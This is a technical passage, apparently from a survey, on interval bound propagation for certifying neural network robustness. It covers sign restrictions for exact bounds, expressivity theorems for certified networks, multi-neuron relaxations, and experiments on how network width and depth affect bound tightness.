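The claim fails if zeros are allowed without limit. Let the first layer be the identity matrix, so that each hidden unit copies one input, and let the second layer be any matrix W. The only path from input j to output i that can have a nonzero effect goes through hidden unit j. No paths can cancel, so IBP is exact, and W can have any of the 2^(d²) sign patterns. So non-negative weights are sufficient for exactness in a linear network but not necessary, even after flips.

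A conference poster by Mao and colleagues overlooks this case. It presents the product matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−3, 4) as an example that is not propagation invariant, without any condition on the two layers that produce it. With an identity first layer, the same product is propagation invariant. A dense pair of layers with this product is

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & -3.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

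The optimal radii are 3ε and 7ε in both cases, but IBP returns 4ε and 8ε for the dense layers. Whether bounds are exact depends on how the layers divide up the computation as well as on the function they compute together.

The conference version of the paper, which Mao and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2024, required only that the relevant columns of W⁽¹⁾ and rows of W⁽²⁾ be "all non-zero". This could mean that every entry is nonzero, or merely that no column or row consists entirely of zeros. The identity example shows that the theorem is false on the second, weaker reading. The proof in that version also has a gap on this reading, because it relies on the claim that if all paths from input j to output i are positive, the column of weights out of the input and the row of weights into the output must have identical signs. With an identity first layer and the product above, the first input's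 column has signs (+, 0) and the first output's row has signs (+, +), yet no path is negative. The current version closes the gap by requiring a nonzero weight for every hidden unit. Mao and colleagues have also formalized its theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

The new condition is stricter than the proof needs. The proof uses a single hidden unit k, so the restriction applies to any two inputs and two outputs for which one hidden unit has nonzero weights from both inputs and to both outputs. It doesn't apply to the identity network, because none of its hidden units combines two inputs, or to a network with W in the first layer and the identity in the second, because no hidden unit feeds two outputs. In both cases one of the layers does nothing, so the network is equivalent to a single linear layer.

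Convolutional networks also have many zeros, since each neuron in an early layer is connected only to a small patch of the image. In the linear model, these zeros don't do much to avoid the restriction, because the proof also applies to a neuron k in any hidden layer of a deeper network, with paths replacing the single weights into and out of k. Two distant pixels may share no neuron in the first layer, but they normally share many by the last hidden layer, particularly if that layer is fully connected. So the counterexample refutes the theorem in its loosest form, but it doesn't give ordinary image classifiers an easy way around the restriction. The restriction comes from neurons that combine many inputs and serve several outputs, and hidden layers are useful largely because they contain such neurons.

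### A restriction on signs

Unlike weight decay and other regularization penalties that keep weights small, propagation invariance places no limit on the size of any weight, since scaling a layer does not change tightness. In a dense network, every weight can also change slightly in any direction without making the bounds inexact, as long as it keeps its sign. The network keeps all its adjustable parameters, but training has to find a solution within a small fraction of the possible sign patterns.

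In a dense two-layer network of width d whose interval bounds are exact, the flips described above determine the sign of every weight. There is one flip choice for each input, hidden unit and output, or 3d in total. Reversing all of these choices at once leaves every weight's sign unchanged, so 3d − 1 of the 2d² signs can be chosen freely. For d = 10, this is 29 of 200.

More layers make the restriction tighter. The triangle inequality applies to paths of any length, so a deep linear network is propagation invariant exactly when all paths from a given input to a given output agree in sign. If no weight is zero, every pair of neighbouring layers must then satisfy Lemma 3.3 as well. Otherwise, two paths with opposite signs through that pair could be extended along the same connections to an input and an output, and the extended paths would also have opposite signs. Such a network with L layers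 of width d has (L + 1)d − 1 free signs among its Ld² weights, so seven layers of width 10 have 79 free signs among 700 weights. At this width, each further layer adds 100 weights but only ten free signs, and the number of free signs in the product matrix stays at 19.

Breaking the rule also loosens the bounds more as depth increases. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that rotates its two inputs by 45 degrees. Its matrix has three positive entries and one negative one, all of size 1/√2. At each layer, IBP encloses the rotated box in a new axis-aligned box, which multiplies the radius by √2. Eight such layers make a full turn, so the network returns its input unchanged, but the interval radius has grown 16-fold.

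Lin and colleagues also tested what happens if training pushes weights towards a single sign. They added a penalty to the training loss,

$$\sum_i \gamma\,\|W_i^{-}\| + (1-\gamma)\,\|W_i^{+}\|, \qquad \gamma = 0.9,$$

where W⁻ᵢ and W⁺ᵢ contain the negative and the positive weights of layer i, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Without the penalty, the weights of their MNIST networks had a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero. With it, all negative weights shrank to almost nothing. They then ran a complete verifier that uses interval analysis, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. For networks with two hidden layers, a stronger penalty raised the share of images on which the verifier finished to as much as 90%. Accuracy usually fell somewhat, and fell more in a network with five hidden layers. Beyond a certain strength, the losses in accuracy and robustness became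 prohibitive. When they combined the penalty with an IBP loss, the five-layer network tolerated only a narrow range of strengths, and past that range the results varied widely between random seeds.

This agrees with the theory, since sign restrictions make networks easier to verify but somewhat less accurate, and the loss of accuracy is larger with more layers. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of signs. The penalty also shrinks positive weights, although one ninth as strongly, and smaller weights make a network less sensitive to its inputs whatever their signs. The penalty is also stricter than exactness requires, because it favours positive over negative values for every weight, whereas an exact network may have negative weights in any pattern that flips can remove. Consistent signs alone may therefore reduce accuracy less than the experiment suggests.

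### From linear networks to ReLU networks

If a deep linear network is propagation invariant, the ReLU network with the same weights also has exact interval bounds on every box, with or without biases. IBP computes the upper bound of an output by setting each hidden neuron to the upper end of its interval where the paths from that neuron to the output are positive, and to the lower end where they are negative. When all paths from each input to the output agree in sign, one corner of the input box brings all these neurons to the required ends at once. At this corner, every input with positive paths takes its largest value and every input with negative paths takes its smallest. ReLU is nondecreasing, so placing it between the layers does not change which corner this is. The network therefore reaches IBP's upper bound at this corner and its lower bound at the opposite corner.

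The necessary condition carries over only locally. Near a given input, only the paths through active neurons have to agree in sign. This is why the network with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) had a local tightness of 1 at (0.2, 0.6), where one hidden neuron is inactive, even though its weights break the sign rule. Similarly, the limit of 2d − 1 free signs applies to the local product matrix at each input, whose signs can differ from one input to another.

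A ReLU network can therefore be locally exact almost everywhere and still compute functions that no exact linear network can. For example, the hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) add up to |x|, which falls on one side of zero and rises on the other. The paths through them have opposite signs, but the neurons are never active together, so local tightness is 1 at every x except 0. On a box that includes zero, however, IBP treats both neurons as if they could be large at once. For x in [−1, 1], it returns [0, 2], although |x| ranges only over [0, 1].

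The linear analysis describes a real network more accurately when fewer neurons switch on or off within the region. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% for the networks and radii usual in this literature. On that estimate, the sign rule for active paths describes most of the network's behavior around any one image. Different images activate different neurons, though all images share the same weights. If two neurons are active together on some image and have conflicting paths, the bounds for that image cannot be exact, but neurons that are never active together can have opposite signs without making the local bounds inexact. ReLU networks therefore have more freedom than the sign count for linear networks suggests, and that count alone cannot predict how much accuracy a trained network will lose.

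## Which functions interval-certifiable networks can represent

The sign conditions restrict the weights of one network, but many networks compute the same function, and their interval bounds can differ widely. If every accurate and robust classifier can be computed by some network with good interval bounds, IBP's loss of accuracy cannot come from limits on what such networks can represent. Several theorems show that a network with nearly exact bounds always exists, but one with exact bounds often does not.

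### The maximum of two inputs

Let x and y each range over [0, 1]. One way to compute their maximum is

$$\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y).$$

For x and y in [0, 1], the true range of ReLU(x − y) + y is [0, 1]. IBP gives x − y the interval [−1, 1] and its ReLU the interval [0, 1]. It then adds the interval of y and returns [0, 2]. Reaching 2 would require y = 1 and x − y = 1 at once, but then x would be 2, which is outside its range.

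Now add one more ReLU that cuts off everything above 1:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y))\big).$$

The maximum never exceeds 1 on this square, so the new network computes the same function there, but IBP now returns the exact range, [0, 1]. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) shows the same effect with two networks that compute the same one-input function, whose range is [0, 1]. The interval bounds are [0, 1.5] for one network and [0, 1] for the other.

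The extra ReLU tightens the bound only on boxes where the old upper bound was above 1. If both inputs range over [0, 0.5], interval bound propagation gives [0, 1] for both networks, twice the width of the true range.

Clipping at many heights fixes this, at the price of a small error in the function. Cut the range [0, 1] into N slices of height h = 1/N, and let sₖ(x) be the part of x that falls into slice k: zero if x is below the slice, h if x is above it, and x − kh in between. The network

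$$n(x, y) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \min\big(h,\; s_k(x) + s_k(y)\big)$$

needs five ReLUs per slice, since min(h, z) is h − ReLU(h − z). If x and y fall into different slices, n equals the maximum. If they share a slice, n counts part of it twice, but the overshoot is at most h/2. Every path through this network has a positive sign, so IBP bounds n exactly on every box, and these bounds lie within h/2 of the true range of the maximum. With ten slices, the network has 50 ReLUs and an error of at most 0.05. When both inputs range over [0, 0.5], IBP returns [0, 0.5].

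### Nearly exact bounds for every continuous function

Baader, Mirman and Vechev prove that something similar is possible for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in this set,

$$[\,l + \delta,\; u - \delta\,] \;\subseteq\; n^\sharp(B) \;\subseteq\; [\,l - \delta,\; u + \delta\,].$$

Here l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on B, and n♯(B) is the interval that IBP returns for n. The same network must satisfy this for every box. If B is a single point, the statement reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, under which a neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. For functions with several outputs, the result holds for each output separately.

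In the proof, Baader and colleagues also cut f into slices of height δ/2 and build a subnetwork for each slice from "bumps" on a fine grid. A bump equals 1 on one box of the grid and falls to 0 before the next grid points. The subnetwork adds up the bumps that cover the places where f lies above the slice, and clips the sum at 1. If f is well above the slice throughout B, one of these bumps equals 1 on all of B. The other bumps are never negative, so after clipping IBP returns exactly 1. If f is well below the slice throughout B, every bump is 0 on B and IBP returns exactly 0. If f runs through the whole slice within B, the subnetwork's interval is [0, 1], which is correct. Only the two slices nearest to each end of f's range on B can add error, and clipping limits each error to δ/2.

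This applies to a classifier if we replace each logit with its lead over the highest other logit, which doesn't change the prediction. Where the original classifier predicts class t throughout a region, the new score of t has some positive minimum m there, and all other new scores are at most −m. If a network approximates the new scores with δ smaller than m, its interval for t therefore lies above all the others. For a finite test set, we can choose δ below the smallest such m, and IBP then certifies the network on every test input where the original classifier is robust. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find such a network, either the network was too small or the optimizer failed.

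The theorem limits the absolute error of the bounds, which guarantees that robustness proofs can succeed but doesn't guarantee a high tightness ratio τ. On a box where f changes by much less than δ, the interval may be many times wider than the range of outputs the network actually produces.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to a large class of activation functions that it calls squashable. An activation is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at different finite values on the left and right, or if a small network using it can compute such a function. Sigmoid and tanh qualify directly. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. Multiplying the input of such a function by a large constant gives a near-perfect step, and the difference of two steps picks out an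 interval. A sigmoid never quite reaches its limits, so the proof needs thinner slices, of height δ/3.

### Where exact bounds are impossible

Mirman, Baader and Vechev prove a limitation of IBP in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), published in a journal in 2022 as *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*. Suppose a ReLU network gives the same output v at every point of a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let B be the smallest box containing that set. Then there is a smaller box, strictly inside B in every coordinate where B has positive width, for which the IBP bounds already contain v.

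The absolute value, for example, equals 1 at both −1 and 1. For any network that computes |x|, the IBP bounds include 1 on some interval strictly between −1 and 1, although |x| is smaller than 1 everywhere on it. No ReLU network for |x| can therefore have exact interval bounds on every box. The maximum has the same problem, since it equals 1 at both (0, 1) and (1, 0). The IBP bounds must include 1 on some box strictly inside the unit square, where the maximum is always smaller than 1.

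The sliced network n avoids the contradiction because it is not exactly the maximum. With ten slices, n(0.95, 0.95) is 1, so its interval bounds can contain 1 and still be exact.

The proof splits the network into elementary operations and works backwards from v. With addition, for example, if every pair in a set sums to v, the coordinates of the centre of the smallest box around that set also sum to v. Interval arithmetic can therefore produce v from a point away from the box's edges, even if no input gives the two summands those central values together.

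For functions of a single input, the argument excludes everything that rises in one place and falls in another. Around any valley there are two points of equal height with only lower values between them, and around any peak there are two with only higher values between them. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves the converse for continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. Every monotone function of this kind on an interval has a ReLU network with exact IBP bounds on every box.

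Mirman and colleagues also apply their theorem to a classification problem with a positive point at 0 and negative points at −2 and 2. Intervals of equal radius around these points touch when the radius reaches 1. No ReLU network lets IBP prove the correct sign on all three intervals at every radius below 1. Such a network would be negative just outside −1 and 1 and positive just inside, so it would equal 0 at both points. IBP's output bounds would then include 0 for some interval strictly between −1 and 1, and the proof would fail at some radius below 1.

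They offer this to explain the gap between certified and standard accuracy. That seems too strong, because the result depends on the regions coming arbitrarily close to each other. For any fixed radius α below 1, the function 1 − |x| is at least 1 − α on the middle region and at most −(1 − α) on the other two, so the universal approximation theorem with δ < 1 − α gives a network that IBP certifies on all three. This network can depend on α, and the result rules out only a single network that works for every radius below 1.

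Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 use a fixed perturbation radius. If the regions of that radius around training images of different classes neither overlap nor touch, some continuous function separates them with a positive margin, and IBP can certify every training image on some ReLU network. This result does not extend to accuracy on new images, but it implies that the impossibility of exact bounds cannot by itself explain why IBP training reduces accuracy.

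### Whether more precise relaxations remove the limit

Baader, Müller and colleagues asked the same question of more precise methods, again requiring one network with exact bounds on every box. They considered DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, with its lower line for every unstable ReLU fixed either at zero or at the identity. They also considered the triangle relaxation, which uses the convex hull of each ReLU and is the most precise method that treats neurons one at a time. Multi-neuron relaxations describe several neurons of a layer jointly. The results below are for piecewise linear functions of one input.

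| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

More precise relaxations are also exact for more of the networks that encode a given function. A convex function with ten kinks can be written as a linear function plus ten ReLUs. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, so there are 1,024 ways to write the function. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, but DeepPoly with its lower line at zero is exact for only one. Baader, Müller and colleagues suggest that training with more precise relaxations could therefore find better networks, if its optimization problems can be solved.

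The advantage shrinks with two inputs. No finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box, even though the function is convex and monotone and its range is easy to compute by hand. The proof zooms in on a point of the diagonal x = y until the only ReLUs that still switch do so on the diagonal. There, replacing the network with y + ReLU(x − y) does not loosen the triangle bounds. The triangle relaxation of this smaller network gives [0, 1.5] on the unit square, where the true range is [0, 1], so the original network cannot have exact bounds either.

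Unlike the triangle relaxation, even a weak multi-neuron relaxation gives the exact range [0, 1] for y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. The multi-neuron relaxation keeps the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the two terms cannot add up to more than 1.

These relaxations also fail on some deeper networks. For any region larger than a point and any error T, Mao, Zhang and Vechev construct a ReLU network on which even the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation is wrong by at least T. For example, with one input x in [−1, 1], the hidden neurons ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(x) trace a bent path from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1). Any convex set that contains this path also contains the point (1, 0.5), which no input reaches. The later layers compute a function that is 0 at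 this point but at least T along the path, so the lower bound is at most 0 when the true minimum is T. Treating any fixed share of the layers below 100% jointly doesn't remove the problem, because adding enough layers that copy their input makes the relaxation fail again.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev also prove that, for one given region, any piecewise linear function has a network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. They describe this as impossible for methods that treat neurons one at a time, but the impossibility theorem they cite is about exact bounds on every box. On a single box, IBP already bounds the clipped maximum network above exactly. Clipping works the same way for any function whose minimum and maximum on the box are known, and their own proof relies on clipping at these values. The advantage of multi-neuron relaxations is instead that they can bound some networks,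 such as y + ReLU(x − y), exactly on every box without clipping.

### Network size and the search for weights

Universal approximation does not limit network size, and the networks in the proofs are far too large to build. Wang and colleagues note that both constructions grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, a grid with only two points per coordinate would have 2³⁰⁷² points, a number with 925 digits. A single bump needs thousands of neurons at this input size. For m inputs, it takes 4m + 2 ReLUs in the construction of Wang and colleagues and 10m − 3 in the earlier one.

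Depth also affects what IBP can certify. Mirman and colleagues consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, and networks that output exactly 1 or −1 at these points. With one hidden layer, IBP cannot certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points at radius α. At α = 0.1, the limit applies from 25 points onwards, even though the regions around the points are far apart. A network with one hidden layer can still classify any number of these points robustly with a zigzag function. But each turn needs another change of slope, and towards one end of the row more and more active neurons have slopes that largely cancel. IBP adds the absolute values of these slopes, so its interval eventually becomes wider than the margin. Ordinary universal approximation needs only one hidden layer, but more are needed if the network must also have good interval bounds.

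A cleverer construction cannot be efficient in general either, according to a hardness result of Wang and colleagues. They show that finding a network's range to within δ, when its inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1, is NP-hard and coNP-hard for any δ below 1/2. For δ of at least 1/2, the answer "0.5" is always good enough. The proof of NP-hardness turns a logical formula into a network whose maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − δ if none does. If an efficient procedure could convert any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, a single IBP pass through the converted network would solve the task. Unless P = NP, no such procedure exists, and Wang and colleagues infer that building a provably robust network is hard even for someone who already has a robust one.

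This result concerns the worst case, and the networks in its proof encode logic puzzles rather than classify photographs. Also, conversion must reproduce a given classifier, whereas IBP training chooses the function and the weights together and can give up some accuracy for weights with tighter bounds. How much accuracy it must give up at a realistic network size remains open, since none of these theorems limits the certified accuracy that, for example, a seven-layer convolutional network can reach on CIFAR-10.

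## How width and depth change tightness

A network with random weights has very loose interval bounds, and adding neurons or layers makes them looser. Mao and colleagues derive formulas for both effects in deep linear networks. They then train networks of many sizes with IBP and conclude that it works best with networks that are wide but only moderately deep. The formulas for untrained networks are sound, and the one for depth even understates the effect. The inference from these formulas to the accuracy of trained networks is much less well supported.

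### Two random layers

In a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons, d paths connect input j to output i, one through each hidden neuron. Each path's effect is the product of two weights, which we assume are drawn independently from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ for the first and second layers. IBP adds up the absolute values of these effects, while the network adds up the effects themselves, which mostly cancel because they are as likely to be negative as positive.

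A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The two weights on a path are independent, so the path's average absolute effect is (2/π)σ₁σ₂. For all d paths together, the expected IBP total is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\big|W^{(2)}_{ik}W^{(1)}_{kj}\big| = \frac{2}{\pi}\,\sigma_1\sigma_2\,d .$$

For the real total, hold the first layer's weights fixed for a moment. The total is then a weighted sum of independent normal variables, which is itself normal, and its standard deviation is σ₂ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights W⁽¹⁾ₖⱼ. For large d this square root is close to σ₁√d, so

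$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{d}W^{(2)}_{ik}W^{(1)}_{kj}\Big| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_1\sigma_2\sqrt{d} .$$

To get the radii of the two boxes, we multiply each expression by the input radii and add up over the inputs, which changes both by the same factor. Lemma 3.7 of Mao and colleagues gives their ratio:

$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\big)}{d\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d}{2}\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}} .$$

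The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions. It appears because the lemma uses the exact average of the square root instead of the σ₁√d used in the derivation above. τ(d) is the ratio of the two expected radii, so the tightness of a single random network can be somewhat higher or lower.

With one hidden neuron, the tightness τ is 1, because there is only one path and nothing cancels. With two, τ is π/4, or about 0.79. With 500, it is 0.056. That width is close to the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer of CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network on which researchers compare most certified training methods. Quadrupling the width halves the tightness, so 2,000 hidden neurons give 0.028.

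A tightness of 0.056 means that about 47% of the total path effect comes from paths whose sign opposes the majority for their input. The maximum is 50%, where the positive and negative effects cancel completely. IBP training therefore starts from weights that violate the sign rule for exact bounds almost as much as possible.

### More layers

For a network with L layers, Mao and colleagues group neighbouring layers into pairs and apply the lemma to each pair. Between pairs they use the triangle inequality, which ignores any further cancellation. The pairs are independent, so their expected values multiply, and Corollary 3.8 follows:

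$$\tau \le \tau(d_{\min})^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor} .$$

Here d_min is the smallest hidden width and ⌊L/2⌋ is the number of complete pairs. A seven-layer network with hidden width 500 has three pairs, so its tightness is at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018.

This bound counts the cancellation at only three of the six hidden layers. For Gaussian weights, a small extension of the argument gives the exact value. Change one input coordinate and follow the change through the network. Suppose that the earlier layers have turned it into some vector v. The next layer turns v into d independent normal values with standard deviation σ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. On average, the length therefore grows by a factor of about σ√d, whatever v was. The IBP radius grows by σd√(2/π) at the same layer. The ratio of these two factors is τ(d) again, so every hidden layer contributes one such factor:

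$$\tau = \tau(d_1)\,\tau(d_2)\cdots\tau(d_{L-1}) .$$

For seven layers of width 500, this is 0.056⁶, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is thousands of times smaller than the corollary's bound. Tightness falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

### The factor for ReLU networks

ReLUs make the bounds of a random network slightly tighter because they switch off about half of the paths. For any nonzero input, each neuron in the first hidden layer is active with probability 1/2, because its incoming weights are equally likely to have all their signs flipped, which would flip the sign of its pre-activation. Only active neurons contribute to local tightness, so a hidden layer of width d behaves like a linear one of width d/2. This raises the tightness from √(π/2d) to √(π/d), a factor of √2.

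Mao and colleagues state this factor of √2 without qualification in the main text, but Corollary A.2 in the current version of the appendix proves it only in the limit of large width. The corollary's exact formula gives a factor of 1 for a single hidden neuron and about 1.14 for two. The difference hardly matters at realistic widths. In simulations on MNIST, Mao and colleagues estimated the factor as 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, both close to √2 (1.414).

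At width 500, adding ReLUs raises the tightness per hidden layer from 0.056 to 0.079. The layer-by-layer argument also holds for ReLU networks, so a seven-layer one starts with a tightness of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is still practically zero. Mao and colleagues' measurements on untrained versions of CNN7 match the predicted trends in width and depth, both with and without ReLUs.

### Why smaller initial weights don't help tightness

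Rescaling the initial weights can't raise τ, because the product σ₁σ₂ cancels in the ratio of the two expected radii. The initialization of Shi and colleagues keeps the box size constant, so the network's real response to its input has to shrink. It is multiplied by 0.079 at each hidden layer of width 500 and is close to zero after six such layers.

A common alternative for ReLU networks, which He et al. proposed in 2015, sets the standard deviation of the weights to √(2/n). This keeps the real response stable, but the interval bounds then grow by a factor of √(n/π) per layer, or about 12.6 for n = 500. When tightness is low, no weight scale avoids both exploding interval bounds and vanishing signals.

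The ablation by Shi and colleagues shows some of this tension. They trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with batch normalization in every layer. Adding only the new initialization raised the share of test images that IBP failed to certify from 67.01% to 67.63% on the 160-epoch schedule, but lowered it from 69.88% to 69.60% on the 70-epoch one. They suggest that the increase may come from the smaller variance of the outputs. When they also used their two warm-up penalties, one on box width and one on the imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs, the initialization lowered the 160-epoch figure from 66.34% to 65.58%.

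### What a bottleneck does to a box

The formulas for random networks no longer apply once training has changed the weights. To explain why width should still matter, Mao and colleagues look at compression. Images have far more pixel values than independent ways of varying, so a network can in principle compress them through a narrow layer without losing information, but doing so makes interval bounds much looser.

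Suppose that all data points have three coordinates that add up to zero. They lie on a plane, so two hidden neurons are enough to store them. Let the first hidden neuron compute (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the second (x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃)/√6, and let the output layer use the same weights to rebuild the point. Every data point comes back exactly. But a box around a data point also contains points off the plane, and the network moves those onto it. The first output of the network is

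$$\hat{x}_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_3 ,$$

which can change by 4ε/3 when each input changes by at most ε. The optimal box is thus a third wider than the input box. IBP does worse and gives this output a radius of 5ε/3, because it ignores that some of the paths through the two hidden neurons cancel.

Theorem 3.10 gives the general result for a randomly oriented k-dimensional subspace of an input space with N coordinates. The network computes x̂ = UₖUₖᵀx, where the k columns of Uₖ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. For large N, the expected radii are

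$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,r^\dagger}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{2}{\pi}\,k \approx 0.64\,k, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}\,r^*}{\varepsilon} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\sqrt{k} .$$

The first result holds for any k up to N with only a small correction, and in simulations the constant settled at 0.64 once N reached about 100. The second assumes N is much larger than k, and the square-root form also requires k to be fairly large.

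The first formula follows from the size of the weights. Each column of Uₖ has length 1 and N entries, so an average entry has size √(2/(πN)). A hidden neuron's radius is the sum of N input radii weighted by entries of this size, or about ε√(2N/π). Each output then sums k of these radii with weights of the same average size, so N cancels, leaving a factor of 2k/π. In the optimal box, the k paths from each input partly cancel, so their sum grows like √k instead of k.

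For k = 100, IBP makes the box about 64 times wider, while the optimal box is about 8 times wider. The tightness is one eighth, the same value Lemma 3.7 gives for 100 random hidden neurons. Points pass through such a layer without loss, but even the best possible box comes out much larger. If the layer had N neurons, each could copy one input, and both points and boxes would pass through without loss. Extra width can therefore help bound the network even when it isn't needed to represent the data.

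The theorem doesn't show that widening a layer always helps. The enlargement factor grows with k, so a random bottleneck with 200 neurons enlarges boxes more than one with 100. Even at k = N, where the network as a whole returns its input unchanged, randomly chosen perpendicular columns would still give an IBP box about 0.64N times too wide. Width helps only if training finds weights that keep the coordinates separate. For some data, a narrow layer is harmless. If all coordinates of a data point are equal, a single neuron can store their average, and interval bounds on the reconstruction are as narrow as those on the input.

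A classifier also does not need to reconstruct its input and should discard most of the information in an image. Mao and colleagues present reconstruction as a proxy for performance, so experiments are needed to test whether width helps real classifiers.

### Depth after training

Mao and colleagues used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They report the share of training images that IBP certifies, which measures how well a network fits its training objective rather than how well it generalizes. This share rose up to 7 layers and then fell, although deeper networks normally fit their training data better. Tightness fell from a high level in shallow networks to its lowest at 7 layers, then rose again.

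They attribute the decline to regularization. In a deep network, random weights give such loose bounds that training has to restrict the weights severely to make the bounds usable, and the restricted network classifies less accurately. This explanation fits the rise in tightness beyond 7 layers, which their formulas for untrained networks do not predict.

Deep networks may also be harder to train. A 13-layer network can represent anything that a 7-layer one can, with the same interval bounds, if its additional layers copy their input. The values after a ReLU are never negative, so another ReLU leaves them unchanged, and copying adds no paths that could cancel. If the additional layers are wide enough to copy everything and the deeper network still fits the training set worse, then training has failed to find better weights that exist. It is unclear whether loose interval bounds cause this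 failure or whether it would occur with any loss.

Some evidence points to the bounds. Shi and colleagues found that their initialization helps deep models more, because their boxes explode more severely. They also trained residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers that make deep networks easier to train with an ordinary loss. On the 160-epoch CIFAR-10 schedule at 8/255, IBP failed to certify 65.9% of test images for a Wide-ResNet and 66.9% for a ResNeXt, against 65.6% for the plain seven-layer CNN7. The shortcuts were thus not enough for the deeper networks to beat CNN7. However, the three architectures differ in more than depth, and the 0.3-point gap between the Wide-ResNet and CNN7 is about the size of the variation between runs.

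Low initial tightness can't be the whole explanation either. In a fully connected ReLU network with seven layers, making every hidden layer 16 times wider lowers the initial tightness by a factor of 16³, or 4,096, while adding three layers of width 500 lowers it by a factor of about 2,000. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, the fit to the training set kept improving up to 16 times the standard width but got worse beyond 7 layers. If loose initial bounds were the cause, the extra width should have hurt the fit at least as much as the extra layers. The formulas apply only roughly to convolutional networks, but that is unlikely to account for a factor this large.

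Wide networks may make up for their looser bounds by being easier to optimize. Mao and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Yihan Wang and colleagues that IBP training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough.

Inactive neurons could also explain why tightness rises among the deepest networks. Shi and colleagues observed that IBP training tends to make ReLUs inactive over the whole input region, because inactive neurons have tighter bounds. An inactive neuron contributes no paths, so fewer paths can cancel and local tightness tends to rise, but the network also loses capacity. If deeper networks have more inactive neurons, tightness would rise and accuracy would fall without any useful alignment of signs. The effect may be small, because all the networks in the depth experiment used a warm-up penalty that counteracts this tendency. Training the same networks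 with an ordinary loss and counting their inactive neurons would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment did neither.

### Width after training

To test the effect of width, Mao and colleagues trained versions of CNN7 with 0.5 to 16 times the standard number of neurons per layer, again with IBP at 2/255. The share of training images that IBP certified rose with every increase in width, though by less each time, while tightness gradually declined.

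They then compared standard and wider networks on test images, using a complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds. They used plain IBP and two methods that combine it with adversarial training. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, propagates only a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole input region. IBP-R, by De Palma and colleagues, trains on adversarial examples and uses interval bounds only as a regularizer. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

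| Dataset and radius | Method | Width | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 1× → 4× | 98.83 → 98.86 | 98.10 → 98.23 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 1× → 4× | 98.99 → 98.99 | 98.20 → 98.32 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 1× → 4× | 97.44 → 97.66 | 93.26 → 93.35 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 1× → 4× | 98.82 → 98.48 | 93.38 → 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 1× → 2× | 67.93 → 68.06 | 55.85 → 56.18 |
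| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 1× → 2× | 78.43 → 80.46 | 60.87 → 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 1× → 2× | 79.24 → 79.89 | 62.84 → 63.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 1× → 2× | 47.35 → 47.83 | 34.17 → 33.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 1× → 2× | 50.78 → 51.56 | 34.12 → 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 1× → 2× | 25.33 → 25.40 | 19.46 → 19.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 1× → 2× | 28.63 → 28.97 | 21.21 → 21.36 |

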